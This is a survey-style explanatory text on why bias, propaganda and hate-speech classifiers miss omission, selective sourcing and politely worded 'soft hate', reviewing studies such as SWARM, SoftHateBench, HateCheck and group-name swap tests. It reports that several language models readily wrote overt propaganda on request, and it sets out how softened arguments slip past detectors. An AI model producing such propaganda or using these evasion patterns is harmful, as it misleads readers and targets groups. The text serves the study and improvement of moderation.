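A local paper writes, "Complaints about the town's buses have risen by half since the new timetable began. 'I waited twenty minutes in the rain,' said one passenger." Both sentences are true. The writer selected the complaints, emphasised them with a vivid quotation, and omitted that passenger numbers also rose by half. The complaint rate stayed at one for every 2,000 passengers, and more of the buses ran on time. Most readers would still conclude that the service had got worse.

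If passenger numbers had stayed at 40,000 and punctuality had not improved, the same two sentences would have been a fair report. As with the thank-you message to the repair shop, a classifier that receives only the text will get one of the two cases wrong, and more training examples would not change this. A capable model might notice that a rise in complaints means little without the number of passengers, but it cannot get that number from the article. Unlike a dog whistle, an omission does not contain a word whose second meaning a classifier could learn.

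*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines an article as biased by omission if it leaves out important facts that readers need to judge its main claim fairly, even when it contains no false statement. It also describes lopsided use of sources, giving the example of an article that spends eight paragraphs on one side's reasons, data and quotations, and one sentence on the other side, saying only that critics disagreed. This is easier to detect than an omitted fact because a classifier that receives the whole article can compare the space given to each side, but the classifier still can't tell whether the critics had a serious case.

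*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes how the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a conservative German newspaper, reported a poll about the public broadcaster ARD, which conservatives often accuse of being left-wing. The newspaper said that only half of those surveyed considered ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% considered them left-leaning, but it left out the 19% who considered them conservative. The German Press Council, which handles complaints against newspapers, reprimanded the newspaper.

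A careful reader could have suspected an omission here, because half and 22% add up to only 72%. Most omissions don't leave such a numerical gap, and even here the reader can't tell whether the other 28% thought ARD was conservative or had no opinion.

A system needs a second source of information to identify what an article omits. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares the preview of a news story with the full article to test whether the preview misleads by omission. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes comparing articles with one another to find what each leaves out and which sources it uses. This comparison can reveal a missing fact only if another outlet has published it. If every report on an event came from the same press release, the comparison would find nothing missing.

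### What one bias detector missed

Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, examined the kinds of bias their own detector missed. The detector uses three copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. One looks for biased wording, one collects evidence such as loaded terms and unsupported claims, and one checks the framing. When a case is unclear, each copy submits a verdict with supporting quotations, and a program weighs the verdicts.

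The researchers tested the system on BABE, a collection of 4,121 news sentences that experts labelled as biased or neutral. The system found 85% of the biased sentences, with a precision of 87%. The copy that looks for biased wording found only 54% on its own. The full system missed 341 biased sentences. The researchers reviewed a random 100 of these by hand and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the selection of sources and 22 to subtle framing.

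This result is expected if omission leaves no words to detect, but the system's rules also contribute to it. The program ignores a verdict of "biased" unless it comes with a quotation from the text, while a verdict of "neutral" keeps 60% of its weight without one. This rule stops the models from inventing evidence, but it also makes it very hard for the system to flag a sentence whose only fault is an omission, because there are no words to quote.

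The percentages are uncertain. The BABE sentences average 31 words, and any sentence of that length leaves out nearly everything about its subject. To classify a miss as omission, the researchers had to decide what a fair sentence would have included, and the paper reports no second, independent sorting of the misses. The 46% is a share of the misses, which suggests that omission is a common reason for them. It doesn't show how often the system misses omissions, because nobody counted the ones it caught.

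### Judging articles by their publisher or their content

The easiest way to label whole articles is to label their publishers. Jose and colleagues describe QProp, a collection of 51,000 news articles in which every article from a website with a reputation for propaganda counts as propaganda. Creanga and colleagues cite a 2023 system that reached an F1 of 0.98 on it. The system may have reached this score mainly by recognising publishers' styles, as with the sarcasm classifiers trained on headlines from *The Onion*.

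In *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles*, Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,266 Indian articles about a citizenship law and the farmers' protests and label each as pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for an article's slant but only 0.31 for the techniques it used. People can evidently identify which way an article leans more reliably than the techniques that make it lean.

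With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, seems to have labelled every article in the test neutral and therefore missed every slanted one. It labelled 47% of the articles about the citizenship law correctly and 70% of those about the farmers, close to the share of neutral articles in each set. Its average recall over the three labels was exactly one third, the same as for a program that always gives one answer.

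The researchers then had the model list the people and organisations in an article and describe how the article portrayed them before choosing a label. Its average recall rose to 79% and 83%. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because its pooled recall exceeded its pooled precision, which can happen only if it gave some articles more than one label. Even so, the model could find much of the slant when prompted to examine how the article treated each side.

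### Support for Russian narratives in search results

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how well a publisher's reputation predicts what a document supports. They chose twenty narratives that recur in Russian state media and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether sanctions against Russia primarily harm the EU's economy and population. In January 2024, they ran searches about these narratives in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo.

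Two people read each document in English translation and judged whether it supported the narrative, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 2,183 documents in the final set, 388 (18%) did. The researchers compared these labels with the output of several systems, including a blocklist that flags every document from a known propaganda website:

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | 35% | 43% |
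| SetFit, an encoder classifier trained on the data | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 73% |

The blocklist missed 251 supporting documents, 69% of them on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and backfiring on Europe.

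A longer blocklist would not solve the problem. Only about 20% of the documents from news outlets supported the narrative in question, so if the list included all of those outlets, about four in five of the documents it flagged from them would be false alarms. The list's low precision understates how often it flags propaganda, because an article on a propaganda site counts as a false alarm if it promotes a narrative other than the one searched for.

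The language models judged the text itself and found about twice as many supporting documents as the blocklist. They also beat the trained encoder classifiers, which had few positive examples to learn from and read only the first 512 tokens of each document. The two open language models performed almost as well when limited to the same length, so the shortage of examples was probably the main reason the encoders did worse.

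### When models flag too much

The SWARM results also show that false alarms can outnumber missed propaganda. GPT-5-nano's recall and precision imply about 160 false alarms and 93 misses. The model often treated a document about a propaganda topic as if the document endorsed the propaganda. Many of these errors concerned subjects that a journalist can report factually, such as Russia's law against "gay propaganda" or whether Western media censor information.

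As in the Civil Comments test, the counts and the rates give different impressions. GPT-5-nano missed 24% of the supporting documents and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others, but it had more false alarms than misses because more than four times as many documents did not support a narrative. GPT-5.4 had fewer false alarms, about 100, but more misses, about 120. The two models' F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.71, so a large part of the difference between them looks like a change of threshold.

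Human readers made the same mistake as the smaller models. The first two coders disagreed on 16% of the documents, and a third coder chose "does not support" in 62% of these cases. Disagreement was most common when a narrative called for an evaluation, reaching 25% on whether Russia's economy is stable and can prosper despite sanctions, compared with 5% on whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. Agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale that corrects for chance, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the gold labels.

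GPT-5-nano's misses mostly involved economic narratives, including the one about Russia's economy, which a document can support without stating. The model missed this implicit support, and it flagged neutral documents because of their topic. The over-flagging is good evidence that language models don't simply let propaganda through, but it doesn't show that they can recognise slanted framing, since a model that reacts to a topic will flag fair and unfair articles alike.

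Other detectors raise similar false alarms. Joshi and colleagues' system mainly did so on factual reports of partisan events and on emotional but neutral stories about disasters or crime. Jose and colleagues trained encoder classifiers to detect individual techniques, and found that the flag-waving classifier reacted to phrases like "our state" regardless of context. It flagged a sentence in which someone prayed for their state after an earthquake. The name-calling classifier flagged insults that a reporter had merely quoted. Because these classifiers depend on wording, they would also miss the article about the buses.

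### Propaganda written on request

Jose and colleagues also tested whether language models would write propaganda. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3, models from 2024 and early 2025, to turn one-sentence theses from news articles into persuasive articles in the style of propaganda. An encoder classifier they had trained to recognise propaganda articles flagged 99% of GPT-4o's articles, 77% of Llama's and 99% of Mistral's.

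These figures depend on how often the models did what the prompt asked, which was what the researchers wanted to know, so they are not the classifier's recall. Three people checked 200 of Llama's articles in two batches of 100, and agreed with the classifier on 90 in one batch and 93 in the other, so most of the Llama articles it did not flag were probably not propaganda. As with ToxiGen, a label taken from the prompt does not always describe what the model wrote.

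The articles were also unusually easy to recognise. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists. GPT-4o used flag-waving three times as often as humans did, and appeals to fear four times as often. A model asked for propaganda tends to produce the overt kind, with many of the cues that technique detectors detect best. A journalist who slants an ordinary report usually wants it to pass as news, and may slant it only by choosing which figures to print.

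Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, found the same dependence on overt wording in six languages. Four general models from 2024 and 2025 detected openly persuasive AI text more easily than human-written persuasion, but did much worse when the AI text was subtle. The results were similar for all four, so a high score on openly persuasive samples is a poor guide to how a detector will do on subtle ones.

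The SWARM documents are a better guide to ordinary web pages, because nobody wrote them for a test and people read each one before labelling it. On those documents, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4 found 76% and 69% of the supporting cases, well below the 99% for the requested articles. The two studies used different detectors and asked different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much easier the requested articles were. SWARM's questions also concern narratives that the researchers had identified in advance, so they don't cover an article that misleads by omission about a lesser local subject, such as a town's buses.

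## Exclusionary arguments in neutral policy language

The article about the buses could mislead readers only about a timetable, but similar writing can turn readers against a group of people. Often this writing is a policy proposal that gives reasons, contains no insults and breaks no law.

### What policy wording removes

An invented blunt comment reads, "The council should throw the Group X families out of Mill Road. They make me sick." Someone who wanted the same result could write instead, "Eligibility for subsidised housing should reflect long-standing local ties, with a review of existing tenancies." Four things have disappeared:

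| | Blunt comment | Policy proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The Group X families on Mill Road | Nobody in particular |
| Agent | The council | Nobody |
| Act | Throwing families out of their homes | "A review" |
| Emotion | Disgust | None |

Much of this comes from replacing verbs with nouns. "The council evicts a family" includes who acts and who suffers, while "a review of tenancies" leaves both out. Those missing details are also what make the blunt comment easy to classify.

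The proposal may not be hostile. If Group X came to the town five years ago and most other tenants were born there, the rule would remove the families the blunt writer wants gone. If Group X has lived there for generations, the rule would hardly affect it. A councillor with a long waiting list might also propose the rule without thinking of Group X. A classifier that receives only the proposal has to give it the same score in all three cases.

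### From a shared value to a hostile conclusion

Other exclusionary arguments do name the group. Soft hate, for example, uses reasonable-sounding argument to lead the reader to a hostile conclusion about a group. The term began as a legal distinction. *On soft hate speech*, a workshop programme from the Lisbon philosophy institute IFILNOVA, quotes a 2017 definition under which hard hate speech is illegal and soft hate speech is lawful but raises serious concerns about intolerance and discrimination. In *Zooming in on the study of soft hate speech*, Serafis and Assimakopoulos (2024) apply the term to all implicit or indirect hate below the legal threshold, which would include many of the stereotypes and euphemisms discussed earlier.

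The workshop programme describes a Portuguese politician who was charged with hate speech for public messages alleging wrongdoing by Roma but was not convicted. One of the speakers, Dima Mohammed, argues that such messages can give reasons for hatred without saying that anyone should be hated, because the audience can draw that conclusion itself.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, use a theory of argument to separate the steps. An invented argument about Mill Road would divide like this:

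| Step | Content | Stated in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Subsidised homes should go to people who contribute to the town. | Yes |
| Factual claim | Few Group X households on Mill Road pay the local tax. | Yes |
| Premise | Group X takes from the town and gives nothing back. | No |
| Rule | People who only take should lose what they were given. | No |
| Conclusion | Group X should lose its homes. | No |

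The reader combines the value and the claim into the premise, then applies the rule to reach the conclusion. The rule follows a familiar pattern of thought, so readers can apply it without noticing. Su and colleagues call both inferences defeasible, meaning they are generally plausible but new information can overturn them. Here, learning that most tenants in subsidised housing are exempt from the tax, whatever their group, would be enough.

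A glossary of coded terms would not help a classifier detect this argument, because every word in it has its ordinary meaning. The writer can also deny believing the conclusion, since it appears nowhere in the text.

### Detection at three degrees of subtlety

SoftHateBench contains three versions each of 4,745 arguments against 28 groups. Su and colleagues took hateful posts from existing datasets and had DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, identify the hostile conclusion of each post. The model then worked backwards to a value and a claim that would lead a reader to that conclusion. The plainest version states both and names the group. The next replaces the name with a vaguer expression, and the subtlest is a social media post that only insinuates the conclusion.

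The researchers tested twelve systems, most of them small and none newer than 2025. The prompt for the general models told them to flag any advocacy of exclusion or removal of rights, so the instructions covered this kind of hostility. Every item counts as hateful, so the scores are recall. The table gives the average of all twelve systems and a selection of individual results:

| System | Overt hate | Group named | Group vague | Subtlest |
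|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| HateRoBERTa (encoder classifier) | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (guard model) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |

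GPT-5-mini did best on the subtlest posts but still missed half of them. Reasoning before answering did not guarantee success, since the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b had lower recall than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B on every version. The guard model Qwen3Guard-4B was an exception to the pattern, catching 28% of the arguments that named the group but 71% of those that referred to it vaguely. Su and colleagues think it may be sensitive to coded references.

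Politics and ideology was among the hardest domains, along with socio-economic class. The researchers suggest that hostility there often resembles legitimate debate. Their results for class support this but also raise doubts about the labels. Among arguments that named their target, GPT-5-mini flagged 64% of those against the working class and only 20% of those against the elite. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 26% of those against the working class and none of those against the elite.

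Su and colleagues interpret the results for the elite as a failure of the models and a sign of skewed judgement about class. But arguing that powerful people should have less power is ordinary politics, and hate speech rules are usually meant to protect groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. Under such rules, the models would be right to pass many of these texts.

### How much of the drop is real

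Some of the drop from overt to soft hate comes from how the researchers selected the posts. They kept an overt post only if most of eleven detectors flagged it, and about half of the systems they later tested were among those eleven. They also discarded soft versions that a filter made of two other encoder classifiers flagged as hate, so the remaining ones had already passed detectors similar to those tested.

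Average recall fell further, from 43.5% to 21.2%, between the plainest and subtlest versions of the same arguments, and this selection cannot explain that drop. The quality of the items explains part of it. Three annotators checked 500 arguments in all three versions. By majority vote, they could infer a hostile position from 85% of the plainest versions, 76% of the vaguer ones and 64% of the subtlest. They could identify the target group in 68% of the subtlest versions. They also judged whether the hidden steps were coherent, so they probably knew the intended conclusion, which would have made the hostility easier to find.

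If 36% of the subtlest posts do not convey hostility, a system that passes them has made no mistake. In the most favourable case, every post that the systems flagged was valid, and average recall on the valid posts would be

21.2 / 64 ≈ 33%

This is still far below the 76.8% for overt hate. The correction matters more for GPT-5-mini, whose recall on valid posts could be as high as 49.8 / 64, or 78%. Its drop from overt hate would then be about 14 percentage points instead of 42. Its true recall is probably lower, since the model is unlikely to have flagged only valid posts, but the published results don't rule out 78%.

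Like the set of implicit suicidal posts described earlier, the main test had no harmless texts, so it could not reveal over-flagging. In a smaller test, Su and colleagues added harmless counterparts, which they made by reversing the conclusion and generating an argument for it in the same way. They published only accuracy and macro-F1 for three models. If the set was half hateful and half harmless, these two figures are enough to work out the error rates:

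| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Implied recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.6% | 71.1% | 50% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3% | 56.0% | 25% | 0% |
| gpt-oss | 55.1% | 44.1% | 11% | under 1% |

The recall figures in the table are almost certainly correct because they match the three models' scores on the subtlest posts, although the calculation also allows the reverse solution, with high recall and many false alarms. The models rarely flagged harmless counterparts. Their standard for classifying a post as hateful seems to have been strict, and a looser one might have caught more hateful posts.

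However, the harmless texts were easy to classify because they argued that the group should be welcomed or protected. A moderation system also has to recognise sincere arguments for a restriction, such as the councillor's housing rule, but the test includes none.

One published item shows how close the hateful examples can come to ordinary debate. In the original comment, someone said they would have set fire to a Muslim woman's headscarf. The plainest softened version states that public institutions frequently ban clothing associated with a religious ideology, and that several schools and government bodies in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. A news report about such a ban could contain both statements. A reader might also support the ban without wanting anyone attacked, so the softened version does not clearly preserve the position that made the original hateful.

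The style of the items is less of a problem. Annotators who had to tell 155 generated texts from 155 real examples of soft hate from X were right 57% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

### Giving the model the missing premise

Su and colleagues tested whether the models failed to recognise hostility or failed to reconstruct the argument. They gave three small general models the text alone, then added the unstated premise, and then added the rule. Recall rose at each stage for all three models. On the subtlest posts, Qwen3-4B's recall rose from 23.0% with the text alone to 92.4% with the premise and 94.2% with both the premise and the rule. The researchers conclude that the models missed posts mainly because of missing inferential steps.

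The result fits that explanation, but the premise can also state outright what the post only implies. In the Mill Road example, the model would receive the sentence "Group X takes from the town and gives nothing back." This sentence names the target, which the subtlest posts avoid, and makes a derogatory generalisation about it. A model could flag that sentence and ignore the post. Qwen3-4B's 92.4% is close to its 93.5% on overt hate, as one would expect if it had been given overt hate to judge.

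The annotators' judgements support the same conclusion. They found a hostile position in only about 64% of the subtlest posts, but the model flagged 92% when given the premise. If the premise had only restored an inference that the text supports, recall should have risen to about 64%. In roughly 28 or more of every 100 posts, the model flagged hostility that the annotators couldn't infer, so the added premise must have supplied it.

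The experiment therefore shows that a small model recognises the hostility once someone else has stated it. To find out whether inference is the main obstacle, researchers could have the model write the premise itself and include harmless texts to check whether it adds hostile premises to those too. The comment-sorting system of Wang, Tao and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to this test because its language model wrote its own explanations and the data included harmless comments. Its gain was smaller than Qwen3-4B's but is better evidence that reconstructing the unstated part helps.

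### When a statistic is an argument

The factual claim in a soft hate argument is often a number. In *The expression of hate speech against Afro-descendant, Roma, and LGBTQ+ communities*, Carvalho, Caled and colleagues (2024) quote a YouTube comment that rejects the word "minorities" for other groups and otherwise consists of figures. Its writer says that "we" have fallen from 30% of the world's population in 1930 to less than 11%, and will be below 7% in thirty years. The researchers classify this as an appeal to fear.

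A classifier that treats such figures as neutral information will miss the conclusion they support. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found this error in ordinary policy debates. Language models labelled sentences about subjects such as school uniforms, nuclear energy and the minimum wage as for, against or no argument. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was the most accurate model, matching the gold labels on 78% of the sentences.

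The researchers then examined the errors of three of the best models. They attributed about 2,030 errors to the models reading facts or statistics literally and so labeling an argument as neutral. In about 813 others, the models missed implicit criticism. One sentence reported a study in which students at schools without uniforms had higher self-perception scores than students at schools with them. In a debate about uniforms, this finding is an argument against them, but gpt-oss-120b classed the sentence as no argument.

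This weakness varied greatly between models. About 60% of the literal readings came from gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-5.2 rarely made the mistake and had more trouble with complicated sentences, such as those that concede a point before rejecting it. The tendency to treat statistics as neutral is therefore not inherent to language models. However, the study did not cover topics involving hatred of a group, so it does not show how GPT-5.2 would handle hostile arguments.

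The most common error in the study was the opposite one, labelling neutral sentences as arguments. On the death penalty, 43% of all errors were neutral sentences that the models labelled as opposition. One of these sentences only described how little the defects in death penalty laws had changed since the early 1970s. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate some topics with one side of the debate. The small model that over-flagged Russian narratives reacted similarly to topics. Prompting a moderation model to look harder for hidden arguments could therefore make it mistake plain reporting for argument.

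For some of these errors, the gold label is also in dispute. An annotator reviewed 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's answer differed from the original label, and considered 205 of them borderline. The annotator changed the labels of 90 of the borderline sentences, and 83 of the new labels matched the model's answer.

People agree even less about covert hostility than about overt hostility. Carvalho and colleagues had five annotators label 20,590 Portuguese comments, including 534 that all five labelled. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 for overt hate, 0.24 for covert hate (a category that also includes irony) and 0.17 for appeals to fear. The annotators nevertheless labelled more comments as covert hate than as overt hate.

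### Polite language on an extremist forum

If hostile groups prefer civil language, a classifier that relies on profanity will miss much of what they write. *Very Fine People*, Hemphill's report for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, examined how white supremacists write online. The team collected about 275,000 posts from the forum Stormfront, 756,000 from a network of "alt-right" accounts on Twitter and 510,000 from popular parts of Reddit, all from 2015 to 2021.

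Profanity was common on Reddit but rare on Stormfront, where most of the slurs the team looked for appeared in only a handful of posts. The forum's users wrote openly about race in ordinary words. "White" or "whites" appeared in 19% of their posts, and "Jews" appeared in about 5%, compared with 0.01% of posts on Reddit. They also attached "white" to words that usually appear without it, such as "power", "decline" and "genocide". Their grievances stayed much the same from year to year, although the targets changed.

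Hemphill's team trained a simple statistical classifier on words and two-word phrases, and it distinguished Stormfront posts from Reddit posts with 91% accuracy. "Anti-white" was the strongest sign of a Stormfront post. Hemphill recommends that platforms train their classifiers on text from extremist sites, pay attention to such markers, and give less weight to profanity.

However, the 91% does not measure how well a classifier would find polite hate. Reddit users wrote a lot about games and entertainment, while Stormfront users wrote about race and politics, so a program could separate the two sites largely by subject. It would probably have more trouble telling Stormfront posts from a historian's article about white supremacy, which uses many of the same phrases. Hemphill did check that the extremist vocabulary was not simply conservative. The most distinctive words of conservative politicians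 were "house", "today" and "great", whereas "white" was near the top in both extremist samples. But politicians choose their public words carefully, so their language is a poor stand-in for how ordinary people argue about immigration.

The report also doesn't measure what platforms miss, because the team did not run the posts through any platform's classifier and could not see posts that Twitter had already removed. If Twitter had deleted the profane posts, the rest would look polite. Hemphill considers this unlikely, and Twitter's deletions can't explain the civil language on Stormfront, which Twitter does not moderate. The ADL's *How Platforms Rate on Hate* offers more direct evidence about one classifier, acknowledging that the organisation's own detector of antisemitism is better at explicit than subtle language.

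### Whether such arguments should be flagged

In VentureBeat's *To truly target hate speech, moderation must extend beyond civility* (2022), Hemphill argues for acting against polite hostility. Hemphill's reasoning is that hate speech is meant to punish, humiliate and control marginalised groups, and courteous wording can do this as well as abuse can, so rules about tone protect extremists who are polite. Carvalho and colleagues cite a similar argument, that covert hate speech shares the intention to harm and may affect its audience in the same way as overt hate speech.

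A platform that took this advice might leave up more rude speech and remove more politely worded hostility. Undark's *Researchers Ask* (2022), an article on whether enforced civility stifles debate, quotes a researcher who points out that people who discuss politics passionately will not always do so perfectly.

Most soft hate is legal, which is the basis of the case against flagging it. *‘Hate Speech’ Explained*, a guide from the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, separates lawful hate speech from speech that states must or may prohibit. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* cites a 2012 plan that likewise distinguishes punishable speech from speech that merely "raises concerns". Platforms may set stricter rules than the law, but then a company decides which lawful political arguments people may make.

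Courts have struggled with the boundary too. *Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights* criticises that court's case law as inconsistent and argues that it casts doubt on how far the law still protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs. Judges hear both sides and can examine the circumstances in which someone spoke, while a classifier usually has to decide from one text in a fraction of a second.

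Hemphill's advice to look for themes rather than particular terms is difficult to apply in practice. Immigration and policing were the only domestic issues that received measurable attention on Stormfront, and they are also among the most common subjects of lawful debate. A classifier that reacted to those themes would flag many people who want stricter border controls or more police, and some who want the opposite. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the company's decision to reduce moderation as a "trade-off" between such false alarms and misses, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*.

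The two positions are easier to reconcile for some texts than for others. The Mill Road argument works only if the reader accepts that Group X as a whole takes and gives nothing back. This is a derogatory generalisation, and Meta's rules, as The Forward quotes them, already forbid "harmful stereotypes". A moderator could apply such a rule to an implied stereotype without forbidding any view about housing. The proposal about long-standing local ties doesn't depend on any belief about Group X, so a rule against stereotypes would not cover it, even if its author hopes to drive the group out.

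The hardest texts to classify contain only the factual claim. "Few Group X households on Mill Road pay the local tax" could just as easily introduce a plea for job training as a demand for evictions. If the text stops there, neither a classifier nor a moderator can tell from the sentence which conclusion the writer intended.

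## Measuring misses with test sets

Several of the tests described so far had doubtful labels or, like SoftHateBench's main test, no harmless controls. To locate a blind spot, a test needs a narrow definition of one kind of text, enough examples of it, harmless texts that closely resemble the examples, and labels that people have checked.

### Building a test for one kind of text

Suppose a platform suspects that its classifier misses stereotypes conveyed through a described action. The tester first specifies that each test text must describe something a person did, contain no insult, and make sense only if the reader supplies a hostile belief about the group. "Group X opened a shop next door, so I bought a second lock" meets all three conditions. The tester then writes or collects a few hundred such texts and pairs each with a harmless version that changes as few words as possible, such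 as "Group X opened a shop next door, so I bought a second loaf."

A classifier that flags both sentences may simply be reacting to the group's name, and one that flags neither has missed the stereotype. Several people then label all the texts without knowing which label the tester intended, and the tester removes or rewrites the ones they can't agree on. Finally, the tester reports recall and the false positive rate for each kind of text separately. Invented results for a test with four kinds might look like this:

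| Kind of hateful text | Texts | Flagged | Recall | False positive rate on near-twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs | 400 | 392 | 98% | 5% |
| Threats | 300 | 288 | 96% | 3% |
| Open insults | 200 | 190 | 95% | 5% |
| Implied stereotypes | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 89% | 4% |

The classifier misses four in five implied stereotypes, even though its overall recall is 89%. That overall figure depends on the mix of texts, and would be 77% with equal numbers of each kind. The 1% false positive rate for implied stereotypes isn't a strength, because the classifier rarely flags either these texts or the harmless ones that closely resemble them. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar trade-off in real guard models. They raised fewer false alarms on average than general models did, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

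Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, built a test of this kind for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The study, which a software company commissioned, used 2,332 invented messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. A message counted as harmful if a moderator should be alerted to it, so the harmful ones included reports by victims and bystanders of harm that was still going on:

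| Who is writing | Harmful messages | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 814 | 774 | 95% |
| Victim | 258 | 232 | 90% |
| Bystander | 107 | 68 | 64% |
| All | 1,179 | 1,074 | 91% |

Recall was 91% overall but lower for bystanders. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since the main test didn't use the service's settings for reports of harm.

The service flagged 10 of 171 near-twins and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages, so a test with only everyday messages as controls would have shown no false alarms. But near-twins are hard to write. In the first batch, 38 of 71 near-twins written by Gemini 3.1 Pro still contained the harmful element, according to a language-model judge, and Tuzhykov had to have them rewritten.

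A breakdown can also show that a category needs a different threshold rather than a better model. For gambling harm in English, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. Very fine breakdowns are less reliable because they leave few cases in each category. The service caught 58.8% of the messages that overwhelmed someone with affection to win their trust, probably 20 out of 34, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 74%.

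Published research often lacks such detail. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. When a study doesn't fully cover these areas, a high score is weak evidence that its classifier detects implicit hate or protects all groups equally.

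### HateCheck

Software engineers have long tested programs one function at a time, by checking whether specified inputs produce the right outputs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. They listed 59 abilities to test, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that contrast with hateful ones, such as "I love Group X" instead of "I hate Group X". Most of the sentences come from templates into which a program inserts the names of seven groups in turn. Five annotators labelled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

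The results for Perspective, which the researchers tested in December 2020, show why they wanted separate scores:

| Type of sentence | Correct answer | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 100% |
| Implied contempt | Hateful | 85% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No Group X deserves to die") | Harmless | 4% |

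Its overall accuracy of 77% did not show any of this. One of the encoder classifiers in the study had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on ordinary test data. On the HateCheck templates, it correctly classified 35% of the sentences that named women and 69% to 74% of those that named each of the other groups.

HateCheck is a poor test of the subtle hostility described in earlier sections. Its sentences average nine words, and only one of its 18 hateful tests is about implied hostility. Röttger and colleagues left out anything that depends on a conversation, as well as humour, because people disagree about when humour is hateful. The annotators' very high agreement, with a kappa of 0.93, partly reflects these choices. The researchers warn that a good score shows only the absence of the particular weaknesses tested. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages.

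### Swapping the group's name

Newer models score very well on HateCheck. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

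The four models scored between 0.953 and 0.966. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of its sentences may have been in their training data.

To compare groups, the researchers used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. Only the group's name changes within a template, so differences between groups can't come from one group having harder sentences. For each hateful template, they checked whether the model missed the sentence about women and compared that result with its average miss rate on the same sentence about the other six groups. On average, Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups.

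The published figures imply that Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women (9.8%) and an average of 1.5% of those about the other six groups. Sentences about women therefore made up about half of its misses, although women are one of seven groups. The gap between the two miss rates was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax had no clear gap.

The swap also showed that another difference came largely from the makeup of the test set. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of these false alarms were on sentences in which people use a slur about themselves, and HateCheck has such sentences for only some groups. On templates shared by all the groups, the excess fell to 3.6 points.

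The models also gave reasons for their verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its reasons showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women and few or no others. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict, but moderators using such a system would see the same explanation.

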